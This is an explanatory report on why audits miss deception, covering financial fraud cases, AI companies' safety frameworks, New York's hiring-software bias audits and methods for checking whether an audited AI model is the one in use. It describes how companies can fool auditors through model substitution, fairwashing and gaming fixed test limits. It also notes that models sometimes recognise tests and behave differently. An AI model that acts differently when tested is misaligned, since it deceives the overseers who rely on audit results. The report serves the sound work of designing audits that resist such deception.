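The three economists compared the amount of fraud discovered in the two groups. They estimated that the share of frauds discovered in normal times is about one third of the share discovered under the extra scrutiny. Even the closest scrutiny can't reveal more than all the frauds, so at most about a third come to light in normal times. The true share is lower if the extra scrutiny missed some.

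The economists also estimated that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 14 percent. The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. The economists found little sign that the two groups differed before Andersen collapsed, but nobody can observe undetected fraud directly. Their figures are also for finance, where auditors have had more than a century of practice.

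Undiscovered deceptions probably also differ from the famous ones. Wirecard collapsed because it couldn't pay its bills with money that didn't exist. A company that exaggerates how much safety testing it does can still pay its bills, and may never have an accident that prompts anyone to investigate. Deceptions about safety could therefore stay hidden more often than deceptions about money, though nobody has measured this.

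### How the deceptions worked

In each case, the company supplied much of the evidence the checkers relied on and had a lot of control over what they saw. It also knew when the check would come, or could recognise it.

| Company | What it supplied | How it knew about the check | What it controlled | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | Bank statements and screenshots | The audit took place every year | Which documents and contacts the auditors saw | Journalists, a whistleblower and replies from banks |
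| Volkswagen | Cars and laboratory results | The software recognised the test | How the car behaved on the rollers | Measurements on ordinary roads |
| Kingspan | An old test report and wording for the certificate | It applied for the certificate itself | Which version of the product the certifier heard about | A public inquiry with access to internal emails |
| PIP | Production records | TÜV announced its visits | What was in the factory that day | Surgeons and government inspectors |
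| Boeing | Descriptions of its software | It took part in a planned approval process | What the FAA's training group heard | A fatal crash |

The companies' control over the evidence seems to have mattered most. A surprise visit to Wirecard's headquarters would have achieved little if the auditors had still accepted screenshots, but a direct reply from the bank would have exposed the false balance at any time. Surprise mattered more at PIP, where the evidence was in the factory and employees needed time to hide it. Even if regulators had chosen Volkswagen's cars themselves and arrived without warning, the software would have fooled them until they changed the test.

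The deceptions lasted about two to fourteen years, and several ended only after people had been harmed or had lost their savings. An AI company might need to deceive its auditor for much less time. Developers often replace their leading models within months, so a false record of safety tests could go undetected until the model it describes has been replaced.

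## How can a company pass every required check and still be unsafe?

A company that does not care about safety can often meet every requirement honestly without reducing the danger. It then avoids the risk of being caught forging test records.

A hypothetical AI developer's safety framework requires "appropriate" testing before each public release. In March the company tests its chatbot for two weeks, and an auditor confirms that the tests took place and that the chatbot passed. The auditor's report is accurate, but the company chose the word "appropriate" itself, so two weeks was enough to meet the requirement. The chatbot also passed partly because engineers had trained it on questions much like those in the test. The requirement covers only public releases, so it doesn't apply to the company's most capable model, which only its own engineers use. In April the company lets the chatbot run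 programs on customers' computers, an ability that nobody has tested.

The company passed every check, but it wrote the standard itself, the audit's scope left out its most dangerous model, the conclusion is out of date, and the score no longer measures what it should. A well-meaning company could end up in the same position by accident.

### Examining the wrong part of the company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it, even if the auditor is right about that part. They think these errors are easy to make because auditors drift towards what is easiest to examine, which may not be what is most dangerous. They describe four kinds of abstraction error.

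A company can pass every required check and still be unsafe if auditors examine only its best-behaved model. Developers have many models at once, including early versions, cheaper versions and special versions for particular customers. An auditor might find that the public chatbot refuses to help with hacking, but never hear about a less restricted version the company made for one large customer.

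An auditor can also examine the right model in the wrong configuration. A model's behaviour depends on the software around it, such as the filters that block dangerous conversations. Suppose that during the audit, a filter blocks any conversation it rates above 0.5 for risk. Customers later complain that it blocks harmless questions, so the company raises the limit to 0.9. The model is still the one the auditor tested, but people can now get answers that the filter used to block.

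Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A chatbot may refuse to plan a cyberattack but explain, in separate conversations, how to list the computers on a network, find out which software they run and write a program that tries passwords. Another program could ask for each piece and put them together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

The last kind of error concerns security. A company may check its customers' identities and monitor what they do, while hundreds of employees can copy the model's weights from an internal server. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor approved. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

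Legislators can also leave risks out of the law. Brundage and colleagues compare the risks that different rules cover and find that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act omit harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots and AI systems that encourage self-harm. An auditor who checks only what those laws cover has no reason to look for either.

Their solution is to audit the whole company, including its computing hardware. If a developer can't explain what a tenth of its chips were doing in June, it may have trained a model it didn't mention, or it may just keep poor records. But such an audit takes months. The starting level that Brundage and colleagues recommend typically takes a few weeks and covers one system, so an auditor could still make all four errors.

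### Conclusions that go out of date

AI companies change their products often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If a company changes its system once a week, and each change has a 2 percent chance of making the auditor's conclusion wrong, the conclusion has only a 35 percent chance of still being correct after a year (0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35). With yearly audits, customers would still be relying on that conclusion until the next audit.

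*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, describes a possible example at Google. The Midas Project is an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

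When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, for that week the published evaluations described an older model than the one people were using. Google may well have tested the new model, but outsiders had no way to check.

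Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when an assumption stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with new reviews after major releases and automatic monitoring of settings that change often. An indifferent company would then have a reason to call major updates minor, so someone other than the company has to decide which updates are major.

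### Meeting the measure and missing its purpose

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A test about dangerous viruses may show fairly well how much a model could help someone make a weapon, as long as the developer doesn't train the model for the test. But a developer can improve the model's result with little effort by teaching it to refuse questions like those in the test. Someone who words the question differently may still get help.

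A fixed limit also rewards a company for trying until it passes. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that lies on more than half of the questions in an honesty test. The test has 1,000 questions, and the model would lie on 52 percent of such questions in the long run. The model still has about a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company makes five slightly different versions, all equally dishonest, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The company can then release that version and truthfully report its score.

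xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a real limit of this kind. As Gallagher recounts, its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Nothing suggests that xAI tried several versions until one passed, and a score just under a limit can be honest. But a model that lies on 49 percent of the questions passes, so the limit doesn't tell the public much about whether a model is truthful.

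### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the fullest test of a mandatory algorithm audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use certain automated hiring or promotion software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer hires an independent auditor, publishes a summary of the results and tells applicants about the software.

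The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and race. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women go through to the next stage, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The federal agencies that enforce US job discrimination laws generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

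Local Law 144 has no pass mark. City guidance says employers don't have to act on the results, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the software and still comply with this law, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies only on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the score 34 percent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 33 percent each, needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it doesn't need one, although the software has almost the same influence as before.

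For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used AI hiring tools, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have withheld an embarrassing audit, or posted it where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it is obeying the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* adds another possible reason, that some employers stopped using the tools.

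Employers had a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the highest theoretical penalty at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing. This incentive may also explain why nearly all the ratios the researchers found were above 0.8.

### Audits that reveal little about the employer

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. The results were less favorable than those in the earlier study. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The audits required by the law therefore revealed some possible discrimination, but the researchers concluded that many audits that followed the rules were still incomplete,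 and perhaps inaccurate.

The rules allow a software vendor to pool data from several employers. Say ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth selects 50 men and 20 women. The tenth employer's own impact ratio for women is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 0.47 ÷ 0.5 = 0.94, which looks fine, and all ten employers can publish it.

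For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may interview only the top scorers. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 from each score above the median, the impact ratio (one group's share divided by the other's) is a perfect 1. The employer might then interview the top 100, with 80 from one group and 20 from the other. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, and the auditor doesn't have to report it.

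In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors' calculations also left out applicants who hadn't given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

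If an employer doesn't have enough real data, the auditor may use invented data. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores average about the same for every group, so such an audit will usually find little bias, even if the software is biased against real applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that even when the data are real, the law lets employers leave out some periods as long as they disclose the omission.

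Publicity then made the audits sound better than they were. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Who checks that the audits happen?

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the city's handling of complaints and its own checks on employers. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible problems, according to an IT company's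 blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

The city relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place. Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The city struggled most to find violations when employers kept quiet about using AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

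The city has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement. By November 2026 the department had a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) was advising companies to make a list of their AI hiring tools. The poor results up to 2025 may therefore be due more to a lack of enforcement than to the limits of Local Law 144 itself.

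Illinois uses revenue and computing power to decide which companies need an audit, so frontier AI developers will find it harder to exempt themselves. But a developer can still choose what data to keep and what counts as a test, and the public, like job applicants, would struggle to notice what is missing.

### DNA software that met the standard

A more detailed standard might seem to be the answer, but crime laboratories have had one since 2020 and their checks still fall short. Many laboratories use software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence would be under two explanations:

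likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(evidence if the suspect did not).

A ratio of one million means that the evidence is a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. The ratio depends partly on human judgement, because an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample.

Before using DNA analysis software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it and work out which kinds of sample it handles reliably. The American standard for this testing is ASB 018. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard's goals with five laboratories' published reports. All five laboratories could count as compliant even though they fell short of those goals.

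The standard was meant to stop laboratories from using the software on kinds of sample where it had failed. In the five reports, the laboratories avoided calling errors failures and set no limits on which kinds of sample the software could be used for. They mostly tested the software by itself, although the standard is meant to cover the analysts and equipment too. They also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues blame much of this on undefined terms and on requirements to "address" or "consider" a subject, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing.

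Judges can use a laboratory's limits to decide whether to allow DNA evidence. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. If a laboratory sets no limits, a judge can't use them to identify such a sample. In a third case, *Anderson*, the court treated compliance with the standard as a reason to allow the evidence. A vague standard can therefore do harm by making a judge more confident in the results than the testing justifies.

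Jin and colleagues don't show that any particular DNA result was wrong, and five reports are a small sample. Laboratories also carry out these checks on their own work, so the checks are not independent audits. But an independent auditor would have to apply the same vague wording. Likewise, if an AI developer's framework requires managers to "consider" test results before a release, they can comply by holding a ten-minute meeting about them.

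### Europe's audits of social media platforms

Professional firms audit large online platforms every year under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. They looked at how auditors had checked compliance with rules on recommendations, advertising to children and advertising that uses sensitive personal data.

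Auditors checked the same rules in quite different ways and to different depths, partly because the law doesn't define some of its main terms. For example, a platform must explain the "most significant" criteria behind its recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", and each platform and auditor has to decide what those phrases mean. The law also sets no fixed threshold for how much evidence is enough.

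The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods work well for a payment system, whose behavior will probably stay the same from day to day, but a recommendation system responds to each user and changes constantly. It can also give false information about itself. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok, which tells users why it has recommended a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos. An auditor who checked only that TikTok gives users a reason would have found nothing wrong.

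Solarova and colleagues recommend creating artificial users and recording what the platform shows them. For example, to check the rule against using profiles to target children with advertising, an auditor could set up accounts that behave like teenagers and see which advertisements appear. Solarova and colleagues are not neutral, because they want auditors to use more of the methods that researchers like them develop. They also acknowledge that small choices, such as the length of each session, can change the results. But this method at least measures what the platform does. The researchers also warn that very detailed standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ and keep changing.

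One clear advantage of the European audits over New York's is that the reports go to the European Commission, which can take action against a platform. New York employers only had to post theirs on their own websites.

### Frameworks that a company can loosen

Auditors in Illinois will have to judge AI developers largely by the developers' own safety frameworks. Gallagher argues that these audits achieve little if the frameworks lack substance, and uses Anthropic as the main example because it had made the strongest commitments.

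Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to put particular safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of ability. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If an auditor had found that the company had carried on without those safeguards, the auditor would have had to report a broken promise before version 3.0 but not after it.

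Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's own measurements less trustworthy, much as Goodhart's law predicts. Loosening the promise could then lead the company to measure more honestly, but it would also require less of the company when the results are bad.

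Researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that even a company that initially cares about safety needs money and computing power, and that the people who supply these won't accept promises that reduce their returns. Anthropic's change fits the prediction, though one case can't prove that every company will do the same.

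Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy that law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed it would probably say yes. The law gives every company, even a careful one, a reason to promise less in the one document that officials can enforce, since breaking a promise there can lead to a fine.

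### A disputed promise at OpenAI

SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In the law's first weeks, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

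OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work by themselves over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI may have been sincere, because people often notice gaps in a rule only when it first applies. But its interpretation would also suit a company that did not care about safety, which could make a safeguard depend on an ability that nobody can measure. No auditor could then prove that the safeguard was due. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute like this before a model goes on sale.

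### The case for letting companies write their own frameworks

There are good reasons to let companies write these documents for now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which legislators may write bad methods into law if they act too early, but people may come to harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies choose their own methods and requiring them to disclose the evidence, so that later laws can be better informed. Companies also have much of the technical expertise.

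If a 2023 law had required every developer to test its chatbot with a particular set of written questions about weapons, companies would still be paying for that test in 2026, although much of the danger now comes from agents that act on other people's computers. A developer that had invented a better test would have to run the old one as well, or wait for the legislature to change the law.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53 for similar reasons. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, so technologists should lead. Ball was on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* and later joined OpenAI, and one of that report's writers later joined Anthropic. Their arguments still deserve an answer, but both companies benefit from writing their own frameworks.

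Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to verify what companies claim, but this part of the plan isn't ready. Gallagher notes that 12 frontier AI companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. Gallagher also notes that the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and outside checks on compliance still limited. If companies write the frameworks and nobody verifies them, legislators will learn mainly what companies choose to disclose.

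Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, and would give the job to an independent expert body under government supervision, as the United States does for accounting. But the science would still be immature, and the new body would need many of the experts the companies employ.

Some parts of a framework don't depend on that science, though. Nobody knows exactly how to measure whether a model could escape human control, but a legislature can already require a company to name the person who can stop a release, to finish its tests before the release, and to publish the old wording next to the new whenever it changes the framework. An auditor can check these requirements without settling any scientific dispute, and a company could not meet them by promising to "consider" the subject.

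## Can an auditor tell whether the AI model it tested is the one in use?

An auditor usually has no copy of the AI model it tests. It sends questions to the model on the company's servers and receives answers through an API, a channel that lets one computer program use another. The company's software decides which model answers each request, so the auditor may get a different model from the one the company uses or sells, or the same model with different settings. This is called model substitution.

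An AI company can easily give an auditor a different model from the one its customers use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write a program that recognised a laboratory test, but an AI company usually knows which account belongs to the auditor. It also has several versions of its models ready to run, and an outsider can't see which one answered.

Companies also have reasons to switch models that are unrelated to the audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a busy service may send requests to a version with spare capacity. A provider can also save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. After either change, the audit may not apply to the model that customers get.

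### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

The best-known case of a tested AI model differing from the released one comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety audit. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on LMArena and ranked second. That score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

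*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reports that Meta may have gamed LMArena's ranking by quietly entering a specially tuned version of its model. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. Its announcement had mentioned the experimental version, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and LMArena then updated its own policies.

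Meta had also tried many versions before Llama 4. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singh and colleagues found that one leading developer tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard and then published the top scorer. Singh and colleagues identify that developer as Meta.

Meta had published the weights of the released Llama 4 model, so LMArena could check the result by putting that model through the same kind of vote. Outsiders couldn't have run this check on a model whose weights were secret.

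### Why one test channel isn't enough

In a similar deception called fairwashing, a company gives an auditor answers that look fair while treating its users unfairly. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) proves that an auditor who relies only on a test channel run by the company can't detect fairwashing.

Suppose the company sees the auditor's questions and knows what the auditor will calculate from the answers. If the company's real answers would pass, it can send them. If they would fail, it can send other answers that would pass, if any exist, and the auditor then sees what an honest, fair company might have sent. If no set of answers would pass, every company fails, including the honest ones, so the test is useless.

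The proof concerns yes-or-no decisions and a fairness score, but the reasoning also applies to safety tests. Suppose an auditor asks 500 dangerous questions and passes any model that refuses at least 495. A safe model and a cautious stand-in for an unsafe one can both pass, and asking 5,000 questions through the same channel wouldn't help the auditor tell them apart. Models can also sometimes recognise tests and behave differently, so the results may mislead an auditor even when the company supplies the model in use.

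### Asking the same question twice

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a two-source audit. The auditor collects answers through the official test channel and from a source the company can't adjust for the audit, such as the public website, then compares the two. Researchers have already found differences between TikTok's official data channel and what its users see.

In the simplest case, a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and the auditor can put identical questions to both sources. A single mismatch then shows that the two sources are not using the same system. If the two models differ on a share d of questions, the chance of finding at least one mismatch in n randomly chosen questions is

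1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d).

If the models differ on 5 percent of questions, the auditor needs 59 questions to have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one difference, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. The auditor asks each question twice, for a total of 118 requests. Smaller differences require more questions.

| Share of questions on which the models differ | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of a mismatch |
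|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The last row matters for safety because two models might give the same answers to almost everything people ask and differ only on how to make a weapon. If one ordinary question in 100,000 is about that, a random sample is very unlikely to reveal the difference. The auditor has to ask about weapons directly while posing as an ordinary customer, and the company's misuse filters may block the account.

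The method depends on the company treating this account like any other. If the company recognises the auditor there too, both sources can give the same false picture. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise, for example by using ordinary accounts and different internet connections, but they can't be certain this has worked.

### When honest answers differ

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an honest company's two answers won't always match. The auditor can sort answers into two categories, such as "refused" and "helped", but some will still differ by chance. Let q be the share of pairs that differ by chance when the company is honest, and let γ be the share of answers that the company has changed. The mismatch rate then becomes

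γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q.

The first part counts changed answers that show up as mismatches, and the second counts unchanged answers that differ by chance. If q is 10 percent and the company has changed 5 percent of answers, the mismatch rate rises only from 10 to 14 percent. With 59 pairs, the auditor would expect about six mismatches from an honest company and eight from a dishonest one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably.

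The auditor therefore sets a threshold that an honest company would exceed at most 5 percent of the time, and asks enough questions that a dishonest company would stay below it at most 5 percent of the time. In this example, that takes roughly 700 pairs, about twelve times as many as when answers never vary.

In their main experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a company whose model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It gave women a favourable prediction only 0.24 times as often as men. The company could pass a test that required a ratio of 0.8 by changing about 32 percent of the unfavourable answers about women. The auditor's second source didn't state people's sex, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2 percent of the time. The auditor detected the deception 70 percent of the time when 127 of its 750 queries were cross-checks, and every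 time when about 340 were.

The auditor also has to estimate, without the company's help, how often pairs differ when the model is the same. If the company could persuade the auditor that 14 percent of pairs normally differ, it could dismiss every mismatch in the example above as normal.

Personalisation causes further mismatches. A chatbot may remember earlier conversations or follow different instructions in a phone app than through an API. An auditor can reduce the problem by using new accounts, but then learns less about what long-standing customers see.

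Frequent updates can also make the answers differ, even if the company is honest. If it changes its model on Tuesday, the answers the auditor got on Monday may not match those customers get on Wednesday. The auditor should collect answers from the tested model and the one customers use at nearly the same time, and needs a reliable record of updates. Otherwise, a company caught giving the auditor a different model can say that it had just released a new version.

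The method fails for models that only the company uses, because no outsider can pose as an ordinary user. An auditor could ask employees to repeat the test questions at their own desks, but the company controls that access too. The public also has no way to notice whether the model in use differs from the one tested.

### Questions with answers the auditor already knows

Auditors without a second source can sometimes use their own knowledge. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor that already knows the correct answers to a set of cases. The auditor checks whether the model treats two groups equally, and also whether it makes more mistakes than an honest company's model would. A company that changes answers to look fair may introduce errors that the second check can detect.

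This method works only if the company doesn't know what the auditor knows. If the company does know, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The method therefore doesn't protect an auditor who relies on a public set of test questions.

Even private questions left a lot of room for deception in their experiments. The researchers used employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, and measured the gap between two groups' rates of favourable answers. Simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero in the task of telling whether someone in a photograph was smiling, but companies could still hide some of the gap in the other three settings.

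Smiles are easy to recognise, so unmanipulated models make few mistakes and a manipulated one is easy to detect. On harder tasks, unmanipulated models make more mistakes, and a company can hide changed answers among those mistakes. This is discouraging for safety audits, because even experts disagree about how a good model should answer many questions about dangerous subjects.

### How much can a company change after the audit?

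*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a company could still change its model after an audit if the auditor could hold it to the answers it gave during the test. In the paper's setting, a model makes yes-or-no decisions about a fixed list of people from two groups. The auditor picks at most B people and sees the decisions about them. Afterwards, the company may use any model that makes the same decisions about those people, even if its decisions about everyone else are different.

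The researchers measure unfairness as the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. They prove that the company can always widen the gap by at least

(N − B) ÷ s,

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, and s is the size of the larger group. If B is greater than N, this minimum is zero.

If each group has 1,000 applicants and half of each group is accepted, the gap is zero. To widen it as far as possible, the company would accept the 500 rejected applicants in one group and reject the 500 accepted applicants in the other, so N is 1,000. An auditor who checks the best possible 100 cases prevents 100 of these changes. The company can still make the other 900, which widens the gap to 90 percentage points. To rule out any widening, the auditor would have to check 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants.

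A second theorem covers auditors who must also choose a sample that accurately represents the original model. These auditors can't concentrate on the cases that are easiest to exploit, so the company has more room to change its decisions.

These are worst cases, because the theorems assume the company can use a model that can memorise any pattern of decisions. In experiments on student performance, credit risk and reoffending, Verma and colleagues used ordinary statistical models and, for the student data, small neural networks. The changes a company could make were much smaller than the theory allows. With the reoffending data, a company could change a simple model only slightly if the auditor checked more than about 50 cases. Checking borderline cases also limited the changes more than checking cases chosen at random.

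The results cover one measure of fairness and a single audit, and nobody has derived similar limits for a chatbot that can receive almost any question. Large AI models can memorise a great deal, so the smaller effects in these experiments are only modestly reassuring. Repeated audits and a second source could make it harder for the company to mislead the auditor.

### Recognising a model by its answers

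Different models have different writing habits, so an auditor can look for a statistical signature in the text. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with quantized copies of themselves, the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model its name doesn't reveal which version is answering either, and the company can tell it to give another name.

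Auditors can better tell whether two models are the same if they also see the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. But companies often withhold these. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI's API could return probabilities for the 20 most likely words, while Anthropic's returned none.

A newer test needs only text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is meant to catch providers who secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so. The test adjusts for this shift and counts the answers that are still very surprising. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of them.

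Checking 200 answers cost less than $0.16 in API fees. For each of 26 apparently honest services, the test gave a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. It never detected the substitution in the worst comparison, where the other model was the previous release of the same model. Two older tests detected nothing in similar trials after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate legitimate differences in settings.

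The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights. Anyone can download these for an open model, but frontier developers usually keep theirs secret. Brundage and colleagues think signature tests may detect large changes to a model's weights from outside, but say researchers need to understand the tests' limits better.

### Computer chips that identify the model

Some computer chips can prove which software they are running, a process called hardware attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip can run programs in a sealed area called a secure enclave, and when a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a key derived from the secret one, and outsiders can check the signature.

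*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect an audit with later use of the model. The auditor's tests run in an enclave, which publishes the result together with the model's hash. Customers later send their questions to another enclave, which stops if the model loaded into it has a different hash. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audited model. For every customer who used the system, this would directly confirm that the model in use is the one the auditor tested.

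The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small, quantized Llama model on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and the researchers expect a production version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

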